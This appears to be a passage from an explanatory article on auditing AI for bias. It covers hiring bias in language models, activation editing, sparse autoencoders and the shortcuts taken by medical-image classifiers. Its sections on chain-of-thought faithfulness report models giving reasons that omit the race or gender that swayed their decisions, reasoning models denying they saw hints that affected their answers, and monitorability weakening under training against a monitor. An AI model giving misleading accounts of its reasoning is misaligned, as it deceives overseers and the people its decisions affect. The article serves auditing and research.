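Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most of its bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this for short prompts. They tried four instructions, from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about fairness. Averaged across these instructions, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was at most about 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested.

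The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps reached 12 points, even though the prompts still contained the same instructions against bias. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompts described Meta's culture and allowed only a "yes" or "no" answer. Every gap favored Black candidates over white ones or women over men.

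Meta's careers page praises varied backgrounds and perspectives, so Karvonen and Marks suspected that this language had caused the gaps. But when they deleted it, gaps of a similar size remained.

Part of the explanation may be that the longer, more realistic prompts made the models more selective. Mistral recommended 87% of candidates with the short prompts and 40% with the longer ones. When a model recommends almost everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cut-off for a name to change the decision.

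*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* used Japanese prompts, companies and résumé formats, and found that five models favored women even when told to be fair.

### The same résumé with opposite reasons

Karvonen and Marks examined the written reasons that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in the conditions where each had shown a statistically significant gap. They searched the text for words about race or gender, and also had GPT-4o read it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender.

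They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, because some research suggests that models trained to reason at length describe their reasons more faithfully. In this test, the model recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but the reasoning never acknowledged either.

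In one pair, the same résumé was submitted under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The model noted that all of Williams's experience seemed to be in government or the military, but judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected Baker, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military. It noticed weaknesses in the résumé's format both times, but treated them as a reason for rejection only in Baker's case.

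A model's answers can vary, so some of the 63 decisions might have changed even with the same name. In those cases, the reasoning would have left nothing out. Chance is unlikely to explain all 63 changes, because the overall gap was statistically significant.

A model's written reasoning may reveal less about its decisions on résumés than on harder problems. Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model may need written steps to solve a hard problem but can easily produce a plausible justification for accepting or rejecting a résumé. Because written reasoning can omit features that affect a decision, Arcuschin and colleagues built their automated search for such features.

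Asking for reasons can also change the decision. When the three commercial models had to give reasons before deciding, the racial gap seen with Meta's description disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking for reasoning made models up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. An auditor who asks for reasons from hiring software that normally answers only "yes" or "no" may therefore be studying different decisions from the ones applicants receive.

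### How revealing is visible reasoning in other tasks?

Many researchers want to use chains of thought to catch misbehaving AI systems, and their results are more encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitoring a model's reasoning works better than monitoring its actions alone, and that leading models' reasoning is generally but not perfectly revealing. Longer chains of thought usually reveal more. Short reasoning may have been part of the problem in the hiring tests, since Karvonen and Marks's standard prompt asked for only one or two sentences. But Claude 4 Sonnet wrote far more than that about Williams and Baker and still did not mention race or gender.

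*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes research in which reasoning models denied seeing hints in questions, although those hints had demonstrably affected their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that the faithfulness of a model's reasoning also depends on how and where a prompt conveys someone's preference.

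*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is a fair point about faithfulness. The lending model's explanation correctly gives the payment record as a reason for the refusal, since a better record would have led to approval. But the explanation doesn't show whether the model also relies on district.

Training can make a model's reasoning more or less informative about its output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, note that the link between reasoning and output can weaken when developers shorten the chain of thought or train the model against a monitor. They trained three models with weakened links to make their reasoning more informative about the output, which restored most or all of the lost monitorability. An auditor therefore can't assume that reasoning will be as informative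 in the next version of a model as it was in the last.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran on leading models before their release. Many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

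Since the written reasons were uninformative, Karvonen and Marks also looked inside the models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called an *activation*. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. Karvonen and Marks looked for the directions for race and gender and removed their influence in four steps.

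1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages *r*₊ and *r*₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number usually varies, then rescale the whole list to length 1. The result is a direction, *u*.
3. Measure how far each average lies along this direction and take the midpoint, *b* = ½(*r*₊·*u* + *r*₋·*u*).
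4. Whenever the model processes new text, replace each activation *v* with

*v′* = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

*v*·*u* is the position of *v* along *u*. The change gives every activation the same position, *b*, along *u* and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every layer and for every word.

The loan example shows why Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint. Suppose a lending model stores two numbers for each applicant, *R* and 2*Z*, and adds them to get the score. These numbers average 4.5 and 2 for applicants from district 1, and 4.5 and 0 for applicants from district 0. The direction for district therefore involves only the second number, and the midpoint is 1. Setting the second number to 1 for everyone turns the rule into *R* + 1 ≥ 7, which approves exactly the people who would repay. Setting it to 0 would also make district irrelevant,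 but the lender would then refuse 20 people with a payment record of 6 who would have repaid. In Karvonen and Marks's early tests, setting the position to zero badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, some of which could no longer give valid answers.

Starting from the protected groups would give the same result here. The second number averages 1.6 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, so the direction and the midpoint are unchanged. An auditor could remove the district bonus this way without thinking of district. But if payment records also differed between the groups, the direction would include part of the payment record, and removing that direction would discard some information about who repays.

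The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models, usually to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It worked on real résumés with long company descriptions, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using simple artificial scenarios. They cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that removed only about half of the bias in two smaller models and worked poorly with new prompt formats.

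The table shows the other changes. The test scores come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates are for the realistic prompts.

| | Test score before | Test score after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
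| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit reduced general ability only slightly, except in Gemma-3 12B. It probably also changed how that model judged candidates in general. The model's overall interview rate rose by 13.5 points, but closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower group's rate would add only 6. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the removal of bias, which therefore seems doubtful for this model. With the short prompts, no model's interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

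### Race inferred from a college

A model can guess a candidate's race even when the name is hidden. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added a line about membership in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. Karvonen and Marks chose colleges of roughly similar standing in the same two cities. The models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse.

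A college can suggest other things besides race, such as prestige and academic focus, and a paired test cannot separate their effects. The internal edit provides better evidence because Karvonen and Marks found the direction for race without using any information about colleges, yet neutralizing that direction greatly reduced the preference. This strongly suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

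### Why an intervention is stronger evidence than a probe

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as a person's race, from a model's activations. Yang and colleagues did something similar with X-ray networks. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Suppose the lending model also stores each applicant's month of birth but never adds it to the score. A probe could identify the month perfectly, even though a different month would not affect any decision.

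An intervention changes the internal number and lets the model finish its calculation. If *m* measures the model's output, such as how strongly it prefers "yes" to "no", the effect of changing an internal value *a* to *a′* for an input *x* is

*m*(*x* | do(*a* = *a′*)) − *m*(*x*).

This is a paired test inside the model. Changing the number for district affects the lender's decisions, but changing the month of birth does not.

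Some interventions show only that a model can respond to a concept. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction for expertise by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences a beginner might write. They then shifted the activations toward or away from expertise while three models screened the same 111 résumés.

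| Share of candidates hired | Pushed toward expert | Unchanged | Pushed toward novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The push had a large effect on Llama, but Fuentes and Mueller found that Llama's normal hiring decisions depended on other attributes. So an artificial push can change decisions that the concept does not usually influence. Removing a direction, as Karvonen and Marks did, is a better test of whether the model relied on it.

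Fuentes and Mueller also asked whether a model can have an internal bias that does not appear in its answers. They added remarks such as "I'm a woman, and I'm a developer" to questions about work, then measured each activation's position along the expertise direction and the reading level of the answer. They report that race, gender and income affected the position, while reading level varied mainly with income. However, in the caption to their chart of these results, they report no significant differences by race or gender, so the evidence is clearer for income.

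A real difference in a model's internal representations might never affect its decisions. Karvonen and Marks looked for internal warning signs of bias in models that had seemed fair with short prompts. Models with more internal features related to race or gender also seemed to become more biased with realistic prompts. But Karvonen and Marks tested few models and could not consistently predict which instructions against bias would fail.

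### Removing irrelevant features by hand

To find a direction, researchers first have to choose a concept such as race. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a method for people who do not know in advance what a classifier has learned. They used *sparse autoencoders*, programs that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + error.

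Each *v* is a direction, and each *f* is a number that shows how strongly the feature is present. Most of these numbers are zero. People can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from short biographies whether a person was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier that had learned only gender would have made no mistakes on it. Group DRO could not have helped, because it needs at least some examples of male nurses or female professors.

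The researchers used a faster approximation of the intervention formula to identify 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers. They examined each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They set these features to zero, and in one version also retrained the classifier on the original biographies. The table shows the results on new biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

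| | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. The retrained version came close to this, and was about as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data.

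The experiment used a very small language model, with 70 million parameters, and only two professions. Marks and colleagues themselves judged the features, after choosing gender as the misleading signal, so the experiment is weaker evidence that people would recognize an irrelevant feature they did not expect. The autoencoders' error terms, which nobody can interpret, accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

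Later researchers have mostly used the same task to compare tools. *SAEBench* (2025) removes features automatically and uses the classifier's accuracy afterwards to measure how well an autoencoder separates gender from profession. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests a new way of finding the important features, but people still pick out the gender-related ones by hand. Both tests start from a known misleading feature, so they don't show how well the approach finds unknown ones.

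Autoencoders may also be less necessary than they seemed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a small number of neurons, the basic units of a network, can be enough to explain a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues had less success with neurons. They could interpret almost none of the classifier's individual neurons, and even when they used the balanced biographies to choose 55 neurons to disable, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%. They also needed far more neurons than autoencoder features to explain how the model matches verbs to subjects.

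### Neurons labeled "ethics"

Researchers can easily overinterpret a model's internal activity if they don't also intervene on it. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons were unusually active when the model answered 54 moral questions. A separate AI system had already written a description of each neuron. The researchers counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained words such as "moral" or "fairness", but excluded some matches as false.

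About 5% of the recorded neurons were ethics-related for every kind of question. In 31 versions of the trolley problem, where the model has to decide whether to kill one person to save five, the most active ethics-related neuron typically ranked third among all neurons, compared with ninth in the other questions. Someone could conclude that trolley problems make the model think harder about ethics.

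But much of this difference depends on the label of a single neuron. Its description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people, and it was among the ten most active neurons in all 31 trolley problems. When Dasdan and colleagues stopped counting it as ethics-related, the typical rank fell to sixth or seventh.

Another neuron, whose description mentions pulling a lever, was prominent in 7 of the 16 problems that varied who would die but in only 1 of the 15 that varied how to divert the trolley. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.037), but the researchers chose this neuron after seeing the results. All 16 problems in the first set contain the word "lever", while most of the other 15 don't, so the neuron may simply respond to the word.

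Dasdan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and make no causal claims. They had no comparison questions without moral content, and kept only one set of neuron measurements for each question. Two of their questions differed only in spacing, yet only six of the ten most active neurons were the same. The highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was fourth for one question and second for the other.

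The model's advice came from separate runs, so it could not be linked to the neurons. The model recommended sacrificing one wealthy person to save five homeless people, but not sacrificing one homeless person to save five wealthy people. It may have relied on wealth, or the answers may have differed by chance, since each question was asked only once. Asking both questions many times would help distinguish these explanations without looking inside the model.

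## Systems examined by several methods

Most researchers examine a system with only one method. If two such studies disagree, the cause could be a difference in the methods or in the systems. A few teams have avoided this problem by applying several methods to the same system, most thoroughly in studies of medical images.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that many of these teams took their COVID-19 images from one set of sources and all other images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the X-rays, therefore predicted the disease.

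DeGrave and colleagues trained networks the same way on two image collections. The first combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 NIH images without the disease. The second seemed better because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, although they still came from different hospitals and periods. The table shows the AUCs from a fuller account of the study, DeGrave (2024), *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*.

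| Training images | New images from the same collection | Images from the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the first network lost about half its advantage over guessing, and the second lost more. The drop alone is not enough to establish its cause. For example, X-rays in publications might show unusually clear cases. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. It also remained with nine other network designs.

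The researchers then made attribution maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where radiologists look for the disease. They also highlighted the edges of the images, the shoulders, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. In the map for one COVID-19 image, the brightest areas were the bottom corners. The edges probably mattered because patients' positions differed between the sources.

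Next, the researchers trained a generator to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like those with it, and the reverse. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease, but it also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. A map can only highlight a border, whereas the generated images showed how it differed. However, the generator had learned the differences between the two sources without using the classifiers. The classifiers reliably changed their answers for the generated images, but several features had changed at once, so this did not show which ones affected the answers.

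The researchers edited one feature at a time to test whether the networks used it. Replacing the side marker on a healthy patient's X-ray with one from a COVID-19 image raised the predicted chance of disease from about one in a million to just under 50%. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of another image raised the chance from about one in 76,000 to one in 120. Neither prediction passed 50%, but the same edits on a random sample of images confirmed that the networks used both features.

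### Why one test was not enough

When DeGrave and colleagues cropped the images to remove the markers and retrained the networks, performance on the other collection did not improve. The new networks probably used other differences between the sources instead, as the researchers suggest. This result is compatible with the marker swap, which tested what an existing network used, because the cropping tested what a new network would learn without the markers. Someone who had run only the cropping test might have concluded that the markers were harmless.

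Better data helped more. The researchers trained networks on a third collection, in which images with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and period. This collection had about a twentieth as many images as the Valencia collection, but training on it raised the AUC on the first collection from 0.70 to 0.80.

As with chest drains, testing at new hospitals may not reveal a shortcut. In both of the original collections, men were more likely than women to have COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to identify patients' sex, and these had an AUC above 0.98 even on images from the collection they were not trained on. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore use sex and still seem to work elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their COVID-19 networks' performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much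 of the rest came from shortcuts.

Looking at a few attribution maps is not a reliable check. According to DeGrave, several teams had published one to three maps of their COVID-19 systems without noticing a problem. People may also fail to act on a warning sign they see. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), people who saw maps of a model that relied on backgrounds did not reject it as clearly as they rejected models with other faults.

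### Skin lesions and the judgment of dermatologists

The next audit, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, added medical experts. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look similar. Two were smartphone apps, and three came from academic research or were modeled on a competition winner.

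For each classifier, the researchers trained generators to produce two versions of a photograph, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. Unlike the COVID-19 generator, these learned from the classifier itself and were penalized for changes that did not affect its output. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these images without knowing which version was which. They judged which version looked more like melanoma and described any differences in their own words.

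| What changed | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Usually more malignant | Dermatologists use it the same way |
| Irregular pigment network, more colors or a blue-white veil in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Recognized signs of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varied | May indicate sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
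| Hair or skin grooves | Hair varied; grooves made two classifiers' answers more benign | May indicate age or the part of the body |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant | Not an established sign; may reflect skin tone or lighting |
| Pinker image | Varied | Almost certainly irrelevant |

Darker lesions were the difference the dermatologists noticed most often, so the classifiers partly used the same evidence as doctors. But how often the dermatologists noticed a feature does not measure how much it affected the classifiers, since a subtle change can have a large effect. The dermatologists also could not report patterns that people cannot see.

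The researchers confirmed one finding with a paired test in which they changed only the color of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker moved one classifier's answers toward benign and another's toward malignant, as the generated images had suggested. They could not test most other features this way, because existing techniques cannot reliably change, say, a pigment network without changing anything else.

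DeGrave and colleagues think attribution maps would probably have missed most of the features in the table. A map can highlight a lesion but can't show whether its darkness or number of colors matters. It also can't localize a pink tint, because the tint covers the whole image.

In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, suggests that hair might matter because the training images may have included many melanomas on hairy skin. This could explain the results for some ordinary photographs, but in images taken through a dermatologist's magnifying device, hair usually shifted the classifiers' output toward benign.

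### Recent audits of medical images

Generated images can also serve directly as paired tests. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a program that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. They used it to test four published classifiers and found that adding one disease also raised predictions for unrelated ones. Even in the least affected classifier, adding a lung mass raised predictions for every other condition tested, by 20 to 58 percentile points.

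Two radiologists checked 800 edited images and judged 93% realistic. However, an unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of images for most of the other conditions, so some of the extra predictions may have been correct. The editing might also have left traces that only the classifiers could detect. DeGrave and colleagues' random patches were a useful check for this kind of problem.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a classifier on real and edited images. At outside hospitals, its AUC was 1% to 11% higher for five of six conditions than that of a similar classifier trained only on real images. But the edited images usually showed a single requested disease, and the new classifier tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

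Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, combine attribution with subgroup tests to avoid inspecting thousands of attribution maps by hand. They rank image regions by attribution and combine the rankings across a test set for three classifiers: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a characteristic such as sex. If the audited classifier's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced classifier's ranking does, the audited classifier may be using sex as a shortcut.

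The researchers tested this method on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. Reducing the influence of the suspicious regions narrowed gaps in worst-group performance. The rankings are only correlational evidence, since the same region could help identify both a disease and a patient's sex.

### Hiring and lending data

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) compared an impact ratio, changes to inputs, and attribution on one model. Barach trained the model, a stand-in for hiring software, on US census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000, and counted a "yes" as advancing an applicant.

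The impact ratio for women was 0.078, far below the four-fifths threshold. Setting everyone's sex, race and age group to the values that Barach treated as privileged changed 8.0% of decisions. Only 0.9% of decisions went from rejection to acceptance, so the remaining 7.1% must have gone from acceptance to rejection.

Barach also tested whether attribution could identify the decisions that would change, by ranking people by the share of total attribution that went to protected attributes. This ranking had an AUC of 0.265, worse than guessing, because it ignored how close each person was to the cut-off. The same problem occurs in the loan example, where two applicants from district 0 have payment records of 4 and 5. District gets two-thirds of the total attribution for both, but moving to district 1 would change the decision only for the applicant with a 5.

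Ranking people by how far their scores moved when the inputs changed gave an AUC of 0.963. This comparison favors Barach's method, because the same change of inputs also defined the correct answers.

Reversing every affected decision raised the impact ratio for women to 0.449. By Barach's figures, it would also have cut the share of people accepted from 12.8% to about 6.6%, so much of the improvement probably came from rejecting people the model had accepted. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features correlated with the protected attributes, such as education and working hours, and recommends examining them, though some may be good reasons for a hiring decision.

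*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) matched each loan applicant with a similar real applicant from another group who had the same true outcome, then compared the decisions and integrated-gradients attributions for each pair. With three standard fairness methods, about 90% of applicants in a German credit dataset got the same decision as their match but clearly different attributions. On US mortgage records from 2024, an ordinary network's error rates differed by only 0.6 percentage points between white and other applicants, but about half of the applicants got the same decision as their match with different attributions.

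This result is weaker evidence of hidden bias than Popoola and Sheppard suggest. Suppose a lender scores people only by payment record, and an applicant with a record of 2 is matched to someone with a 3. Their method measures each person against the average for people with the same outcome, which is 2.5 for those who default in this example. The two attributions are then −0.5 and +0.5. Because the method compares only the direction of attributions, it gives this pair the worst possible score, although the lender used the same formula for both. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between matched people can affect their measure. A high score is therefore a good reason to run a paired test on the model, but it doesn't prove that the model treats groups differently.

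### Six results for one lending rule

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes counterfactual fairness as mapping "almost directly" onto paired résumé tests. The loan example shows that the two can differ greatly. The table gives the results for the original rule, *R* + 2*Z* ≥ 7. The attribution is for the refused applicant from district 0 with a payment record of 5.

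| Method | Result | Why it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test of group | 0% of decisions change | The formula does not use the group label. |
| Paired test of district | 20% of decisions change | District decides the outcome for everyone with a payment record of 5 or 6. |
| Counterfactual fairness | 12% of decisions change | In the original causal model, changing group moves 60% of people to the other district, and a fifth of them get a different decision. |
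| Attribution to district | −1 point | The applicant's score is one point lower than it would be with the average value for district. |
| Worst-group accuracy | 75% | The lender refuses a quarter of the people in district 0 who would repay. |
| Impact ratio | 0.74 | The lender approves 34% of group 1 and 46% of group 0. |

Removing the district bonus and approving everyone with a payment record of at least 6 would fix all six results. No decisions would change in the first three tests, the attribution to district would be zero, worst-group accuracy would be 100%, and the impact ratio would be 1.

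A lender that looked only at the impact ratio might choose a worse remedy. It could keep the bonus and lower the cut-off from 7 to 6 for group 1. It would then approve 44% of that group, and the ratio would rise to 0.96, which passes the four-fifths rule. But district would still determine 20% of decisions, and changing the group label, which previously had no effect, would now change 10%.

### An order of work for auditors

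These studies suggest starting with existing records, then using attribution or generated images to find suspicious features, and finally testing those features one at a time.

| Step | Data needed | Access to the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the inputs and find out where the training data came from | Records of how developers collected the data | Documentation |
| 2. Compare decisions and errors across groups and sites | Decisions, group membership and, for errors, true outcomes | None beyond its past decisions |
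| 3. Look for features that might be responsible | A large, varied sample of cases | Ability to submit cases; internal weights for gradients and for generators like those in the skin audit |
| 4. Change each suspicious feature alone | Real cases to edit | Ability to submit edited cases |
| 5. Estimate indirect effects of group membership | Data on how groups differ, and a defensible causal model | Ability to submit cases |
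| 6. Correct the system and repeat the tests | Better training data, and cases from a new site | Ability to retrain or change it |

The first step would have been enough to raise doubts about the COVID-19 networks, because the developers' own descriptions showed that the two kinds of image came from different places. In the second step, an auditor should calculate results separately for each job or hospital, because combined results can hide large gaps, as the pymetrics data showed.

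The third step only produces suspicions, so the auditor should examine many cases and involve people who know the field. The fourth step shows whether the system relies on a feature, but it needs controls, such as random patches for images or repeated submissions of an unchanged résumé. Someone should also check that each edit changed only what it was meant to. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* warns that common fairness toolkits are not designed for paired data, so the auditor may have to run McNemar's test separately.

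Before correcting anything, someone has to decide whether the feature should count. The fifth step can help with that decision if people object to the indirect effects of group membership, but it is unnecessary for a plainly arbitrary feature such as the district bonus. The tests have to be repeated after the correction because a retrained system may rely on another shortcut, as the COVID-19 networks probably did after cropping.

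Many auditors will not get this much access. DeGrave and colleagues could not audit several other skin classifiers because the owners refused to share the models' weights. If the owners had let them submit photographs, the researchers could at least have tested whether a pink tint changed the diagnosis.
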